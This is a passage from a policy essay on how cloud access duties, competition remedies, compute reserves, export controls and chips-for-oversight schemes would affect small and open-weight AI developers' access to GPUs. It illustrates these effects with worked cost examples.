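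The guarantee could also apply only to places used by teams that publish their weights, which would make it one of the few market measures aimed specifically at open developers. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* (a different newsletter from Interconnects) floated a related idea, that agencies could work with Nvidia to combine neoclouds' chips into one large cluster and offer university labs a preferential price for open-source research.

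### A duty to serve customers equally

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, would go further. Their paper *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI's infrastructure to railways, telephone networks and electricity. Like them, it is so expensive to build that a few companies end up owning it, and other businesses depend on those companies. American law has often required the owners of such networks to serve all customers on reasonable and equal terms, and Narechania and Sitaraman would apply similar duties to suppliers of chips and cloud computing.

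An equal-access duty would be simple if there were spare chips. A cloud company would have to publish its prices, serve any customer who could pay, and stop favouring its own AI team or a lab it had invested in over a competitor offering the same price.

When demand for chips exceeds supply, someone has to decide what "equal" access means. Suppose a cloud company has 24,000 chips becoming available. A frontier lab wants all of them for five years, and ten small teams each want 2,048 for a month.

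The company could offer everyone the same contract, say five years at $4 an hour, but only the lab could commit to those terms. Serving customers in order of arrival would also favour the lab, because it can book capacity years before a small team has raised its money. An auction would give the capacity to whoever has the most to spend.

It could also give every customer the same fraction of their request. The requests total 44,480 chips, so each customer would get 54%. A small team would get about 1,100 chips and need 61 days instead of 33, which is tolerable. But in the next round, everyone would ask for twice as much.

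A regulator that required cloud companies to share out scarce chips would have to decide whether the rule covered the chips a company uses itself. The same question arose when American railways ran short of coal wagons. The Illinois Central shared out wagons among the mines without counting those that carried its own fuel. The federal regulator ordered it to count them, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910. If a cloud rule covered only rented chips, Google could avoid it by renting out fewer and keeping more for Gemini. If the rule covered all of Google's chips, the regulator would be deciding how many the company's researchers may use.

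A reserved share for short contracts would be easier to enforce. Five percent of 24,000 chips is 1,200, enough for the team of 30 to train its model in 56 days. Six such teams could take turns in a year. The rule would deliberately favour small customers rather than treat all customers equally, but it would address the difficulty they actually have. The reserved chips would have to share a fast network, or the cloud company could meet its quota with leftover chips that don't.

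The main objection is that companies will build less if they can't choose their customers. The seriousness of this risk depends on the size of the duty. For a neocloud with a pre-tax margin of 14.8% whose reserved chips stand empty a quarter of the time, reserving 5% of capacity would cut the margin to 13.7%, while reserving half would cut it to 2.6%. Lenders might also charge more, and a neocloud with expensive loans has little margin to lose. Starting with the hyperscalers would make sense, because they can absorb the cost and are the companies with stakes in closed labs. A price cap would be riskier in a shortage, because high rents pay for new chips.

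The United States, the EU and Britain have not imposed a duty like this on AI computing. Existing competition law is a poor substitute. In the United States, companies are mostly free to choose whom they deal with, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The EU's top court held in *Bronner* (1998) that refusing access is unlawful only under strict conditions, including that the customer can't do without the service. An open developer that could have gone to another neocloud would probably lose under either rule.

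An equal-access rule would help every small buyer, including start-ups with closed models, because suppliers would have to disregard what customers do with the chips. The rule would matter most to open developers if cloud companies were turning them away to protect their own labs, but so far nobody has shown that this is happening.

### Competition remedies

Competition authorities could remove the motive for such refusals by separating cloud businesses from model developers. In the earlier example, refusing an open developer paid off only because the cloud company owned a quarter of a closed lab. If it had to sell that stake, refusing would cost it $1 million in profit with no offsetting gain. Narechania and Sitaraman favour separation for similar reasons.

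Separating cloud companies from AI labs would be a drastic step. Amazon and Google have put billions into Anthropic, and a ban on such investments would have left Anthropic with less money and fewer chips to compete with OpenAI. Google also designs its chips and models together, which separation could disrupt. Separation also wouldn't change cloud companies' ordinary preference for large, reliable customers. A neocloud with no stake in any lab still asks a 30-person team for a three-year commitment and a deposit.

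Limits on exclusive deals could backfire during a shortage. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025, when the two companies loosened the arrangement themselves. OpenAI has since signed large contracts with CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. That is good for competition among cloud providers, but small developers now have to compete with OpenAI for chips at more of those providers. Small developers would benefit more from a limit on how much of a supplier's new capacity one customer may reserve.

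Easier switching between clouds does little for training. The 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large take up roughly 70 terabytes. Moving them out of a cloud at 9 cents a gigabyte, a common list price, would cost about $6,000, compared with a rental bill of several million dollars. Users of open models benefit more. A hospital that has built its records system around one cloud can't easily take an open model to a cheaper host, even though it can move the weights themselves freely.

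| | What authorities can order | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Courts can ban exclusive contracts or make a company sell a business, after the government proves its case | The FTC reported on AI partnerships in January 2025 and is investigating Microsoft |
| United Kingdom | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can order sales after a market investigation, and can set conduct rules for the most powerful digital companies | In July 2025 it recommended considering Amazon and Microsoft for such rules instead of ordering remedies |
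| European Union | The Commission can fine gatekeepers up to 10% of worldwide turnover and, after repeated breaches, order sales | In June 2026 it reached a preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds are gatekeepers |

All three therefore have stronger powers than they have used. The CMA also reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and allowed them all to proceed. The US Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic as part of the case against Google's search business, but dropped the request in March 2025.

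The EU has gone furthest in making it easier to switch cloud providers. Its Data Act has applied since September 2025 and will ban switching charges from 12 January 2027. Designating a cloud provider as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act would add further duties, but not a duty to offer equal access to chips. That act requires fair and equal terms of access only for app stores, search engines and social networks. European legislators would have to extend that list before a developer of open models could use the law to demand access to Amazon's clusters.

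Court cases would also be slow. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and the judge ruled on remedies in September 2025. A developer of open models that was denied a cluster today would need it long before such a case ended.

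## Government control over where chips go

Governments could also decide how many advanced chips companies make, who may buy them and when they are delivered. They could use these powers to give developers of open models priority or to deny them chips.

### Why chips are easy to control

A government could try to steer AI by controlling data, algorithms, researchers or chips. Sastry and colleagues find that chips are the easiest to control. Large data centres are hard to hide, and officials can count chips and look up each chip's speed, but there is no good measure of a researcher's talent. Few companies design and make advanced chips, so a rule on those companies affects nearly every buyer. Algorithms are much harder to contain. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.

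Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" to mean influencing which AI systems people build, and when, by changing who has chips. A government could:

- favour beneficial work, for example by subsidising chip time for cyberdefence and requiring developers to publish the resulting tools
- move computing power between countries, or from large AI companies to universities, start-ups and community projects
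- speed up or slow down AI as a whole
- pool money with other governments for a joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which might publish a model's weights once better models had overtaken it

The paper records disagreement among its authors about which of these would be wise. It does say that narrowing the gap between large AI companies and everyone else may become important, especially if power is becoming concentrated. It also calls for governments to supervise the people they subsidise. Most recipients would use the chips well, but badly supervised grants in other fields have paid for dangerous research.

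The paper has only a few sentences on narrowing that gap within a country, and much more on controlling the pace of AI. Its most detailed proposal, a compute reserve, is designed to slow AI down and might help or hurt open developers.

### How a compute reserve would work

A compute reserve is a public body that buys most or all of the leading chips at market price, then resells them or rents them out at a pace it chooses. In the paper's example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. At its first review, it decides that AI is moving somewhat too fast for society to adapt, so buyers get half of what they ordered over the previous six months. The reserve buys the other half and keeps it for at least six more months.

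Suppose a lab already uses 1.74 million H100-equivalents, as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, and orders another million. The 30 people who want to train an open model have no chips and order 2,048. Assume for now that they can afford to buy them. The reserve doesn't apply to chips that people already have.

| Rule | Lab's chips afterwards | Team's chips afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 2.74 million | 2,048 |
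| Reserve keeps half of every order | 2.24 million (18% fewer) | 1,024 (50% fewer) |
| Orders below 4,000 chips are exempt | 2.21 million (19% fewer) | 2,048 |

A rule that treats every chip order alike hurts the new team most. The established lab can move chips from other work to start its next training run, while the new team's run takes 66 days instead of 33.

Exempting small orders would reduce the lab's chip supply very little. In the last row, small orders are assumed to make up 5% of sales while the reserve still keeps half of all chips. Each large buyer would then receive 47.4% of its order instead of 50%, so the lab would lose another 26,000 chips.

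In practice the 30 people would rent chips from a neocloud, which places large orders. If the neocloud ordered 24,000 chips and got 12,000, it would probably offer them to its biggest customer first. The exemption would therefore have to cover any chips it promised to small customers. Large buyers would also try to qualify, for example by having 50 shell companies order 2,000 chips each. This is a realistic worry. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China.

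The reserved chips might help open developers more than an exemption would. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the reserve could let people use them for less risky AI projects. If the reserve held half of the lab's order, it would have 500,000 chips, and the 30 people would need 0.4% of those for a month. The reserve would also have no stake in a competing lab and no lender demanding a three-year contract.

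### Objections to a reserve

The first objection is cost. Chip makers sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Keeping half of six months' sales would have meant buying over 3 million, for more than $100 billion at the H100's launch price, though newer chips cost less for the same computing power.

That spending might not delay deliveries much. If the reserve held back half of every order for six months, buyers would receive half of their new order and half of the previous one. With orders doubling every nine months, deliveries would run only about 2.7 months behind. The reserve would have to hold more chips, or hold them longer, to create a longer delay.

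The reserve would also probably raise prices, although such a large buyer might get a discount. If GPU rental prices rose by a third, the GPU-hours for a run like Trinity Large would cost nearly $6 million instead of $4.4 million. An exemption for small orders wouldn't protect the team from the higher prices.

Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If the value falls by 30% a year, a $34,000 chip loses about $5,500 in six months. Renting it out over that time at $2.74 an hour would bring in $12,000, before electricity and building costs. So the loss of value is mainly a problem if the chips sit idle.

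The most serious objection is that the reserve's operator could use its power to reward allies or withhold computing power from critics. Sastry and colleagues compare the reserve to a central bank, which governments try to protect from party politics, but they note that societies rarely let officials set the pace of an entire technical field. They leave open whether anyone should have that power.

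### Production limits and country caps

A production quota would be simpler. The government would limit how many AI chips companies could make each year, and the chips would be distributed through the market. Sastry and colleagues call this crude. It would raise prices, which would be worst for people who already struggle to afford computing power. It would also discourage investment in factories, so supply might take years to recover after the quota ended.

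Open developers would gain almost nothing from a quota, because officials couldn't direct the remaining chips to them. The hyperscalers could outbid them for new chips, and the 71% of the world's AI compute that the hyperscalers already own would become more valuable.

The United States came close to imposing quotas by country. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that put few limits on close allies such as Britain and Canada, barred China and some others from buying advanced chips, and capped purchases by the rest. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027. That would be enough for four or five machines the size of Alps, the Swiss supercomputer used to train Apertus. Each chip that a capped country's government put in a public computer would have left one fewer for its companies.

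The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main duties took effect, and had not replaced it by August 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). It considered a version based on the size of each order. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reports that foreign buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a simplified process. Larger orders would need approval in advance, and buyers of 200,000 or more would also have to invest in American data centres. If the 30 people were in Europe and wanted to buy 2,048 of these chips, they would need advance approval. An exemption for small buyers helps only people who adapt existing models unless it covers enough chips for a real training run.

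### Priority for American buyers

In late 2025 Congress considered giving Americans a legal right to buy chips before companies could sell them to China and other "countries of concern". Under US Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the seller would have to advertise the chips to Americans and wait at least 15 business days for requests. An American who asked for some or all of the chips would have priority if they took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. The seller would also have to certify that it had no overdue American orders and expected none for a year.

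Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the sponsors, said the measure would keep small businesses and start-ups from waiting behind China's technology giants. But the 30-person team would have to commit about $70 million within a few weeks to chips it needs for one month. If Microsoft wanted the same chips, Nvidia would choose between the two buyers, because the bill expressly stopped officials from ranking one American buyer above another.

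Large cloud companies would also gain from another clause, which would be useless to a team with no data centres. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to its own data centres in most other countries without a licence, if it passed yearly audits and kept most of its computing power in the United States. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed the bill, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025), and investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) says they favoured this clause.

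The main dispute was over whether exports to China left Americans short of chips. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that TSMC had more willing customers than chips, so every chip sold to China would mean one fewer for another customer. Nvidia said the GAIN AI Act would solve "a problem that does not exist". Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that Chinese buyers would offer less for chips that American buyers could claim at the last minute. It also quoted Amazon and Microsoft executives who said they were short of electricity rather than chips. If electricity is the limit, chips kept from China may go unused in the United States. The memory shortage of 2026 makes Allen's argument look stronger now.

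The Senate passed a version of the measure in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support.

A January 2026 rule on sales of H200s to China kept part of the idea (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must certify that Americans have enough of the chip and that making more for China won't take factory capacity from American users. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May officials had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped these sales. In December Congress was close to passing the AI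 Overwatch Act, which Eastland says would ban sales of the newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would apply whether or not any American wanted the chips.

Small developers may still benefit indirectly when chips stay in the country. The 880,000 approved chips equal about 5% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. A new export order that left extra chips on the American market was one reported cause of the fall in chip rental prices in November. Lower prices benefit every small renter, whether or not it publishes its models.

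A government could help open developers more directly by buying chips ahead of other customers and passing them on to those developers. Sastry and colleagues point to the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the government require chip makers to fill its orders first. Other buyers would then wait a little longer for their chips.

### Chips in exchange for supervision

Under Belfield's proposal, companies could accumulate the chips for a frontier training run only if they accepted safety oversight. An international version, the Secure Chips Agreement, borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member countries would export large numbers of leading chips to a country only if an international agency had found that it supervised frontier AI properly. A country denied these exports could not rely on its existing chips for long, because chips go out of date within a few years.

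The agreement would start with a register of chips, which could at first rely on reports from just six companies. Inspectors would then check at random that chips were where the register listed them. Chips made later might transmit their own location, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission.

The scheme should have little effect on a team that trains a model the size of Trinity Large, because Belfield wants to exempt small-scale computing. Frontier labs could handle the paperwork. The hardest case is an open lab that wants to work near the frontier. The scheme is meant to stop dangerous models from spreading, and it would require companies to protect their weights from theft. An open lab could meet that condition only until it published its weights. Regulators would need to say in advance which test results would allow a release, or the lab might get its chips and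 then be unable to publish the model.

Developers in countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to chips no matter how careful they were. Belfield admits that the scheme could look as unfair as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. The scheme would also encourage smuggling and could antagonise China. However, it would give China a way to regain access, which the present controls do not.

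Such a scheme also depends on knowing where chips are and who uses them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls alone can't verify this after a sale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests concentrating chips in fewer data centres and giving smaller institutions cheap access to shared machines, so that they don't need their own. This might suit a university that already rents computing power, but it would be worse for a hospital that wants to keep its data on site, or for anyone who fears the operator will cut them off.

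### What export controls did to Chinese open developers

American export controls are the best available test of how government chip restrictions affect open developers. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yet most of the leading open models come from Chinese labs.

These labs found several ways around the shortage. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls. Others rented chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until the Commerce Department restricted it in November 2026. Smugglers also brought chips into China. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It combined evidence about chips leaving legal supply chains with evidence about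 dealers inside China, where selling smuggled chips is not a crime. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the Chinese models it counted. DeepSeek has since designed its V4 model to run on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, but accounts differ on which chips it used for training, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*.

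The cost to a lab depends on how it gets its chips. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. At that markup, 2,048 H100s would cost $105–140 million instead of $70 million. Legal but weakened chips can add much less to the cost. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that opposed selling Nvidia's proposed B30A to China, estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one of B300s. Chinese chips also bring extra costs because their software is buggy and poorly documented, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains.

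The controls may also have made openness more attractive. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied how often developers "forked" language-model projects, meaning they copied the code to work on it themselves. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. The proposed explanation is that a model people can run themselves becomes more valuable when foreigners might cut off the alternatives.

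The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. Both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the controls became strict. ChatGPT came out weeks after the October 2022 controls, so interest in language models was about to rise sharply anyway. Chinese developers also had less access to American closed models, which gave them another reason to use open ones.

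People draw opposite lessons from these events. Lawfare calls the controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed and Chinese open models went from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of the use of its top models in 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That finding may not apply to AI labs, because a Chinese chip maker can profit when its American competitors have to leave the market, while an AI lab has fewer chips to choose from.

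The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the shortage is real and will get worse. It calculates that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Moonshot's trouble serving Kimi K3 also suggests that Chinese labs would use more chips if they had them. But Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have fewer chips even without controls.

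Both sides can be right, but the Chinese experience is weak evidence of how a small Western team would cope with a quota. Chinese labs could buy smuggled chips, rent abroad and learn from American models, and some belong to very rich companies. The legal exceptions also favoured large companies. About a quarter of the 880,000 chips that American officials approved for sale were meant for Tencent and Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues.

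The new restrictions on foreign data centres will be a better test of whether Chinese open models have depended more on access to those data centres or on clever engineering. If the models fall further behind in 2027, access was probably more important. A wider gap would also hurt developers in other countries, because many of them build on Chinese models.

### When control would widen access

Government control over chips would widen access if officials filled small buyers' orders in full, included people who rent computing power, and let them use any chips held back. Fixed, published rules would be safer than case-by-case decisions. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 under the same export-control law that lets it restrict chips.

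The same powers would entrench the largest companies if everyone's orders shrank by the same percentage, if scarce chips went to the highest bidder, or if only a company with a large legal department could qualify. These outcomes seem more likely, because large companies help write the rules and a 30-person team can't match their lobbying. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act, and Senator Jim Banks, its main sponsor, says Nvidia spent $5 million opposing it.

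A government that only wants to help open developers doesn't need to control the whole chip supply. The ATOM Project's 10,000 chips would be less than 0.1% of the H100-equivalents sold in 2025, and a government could get them with one order. It would have to justify controlling everyone's chips on grounds of safety or the pace of AI. If it does control them, the law should include an exemption for small developers from the start, because they will have little influence over it later.
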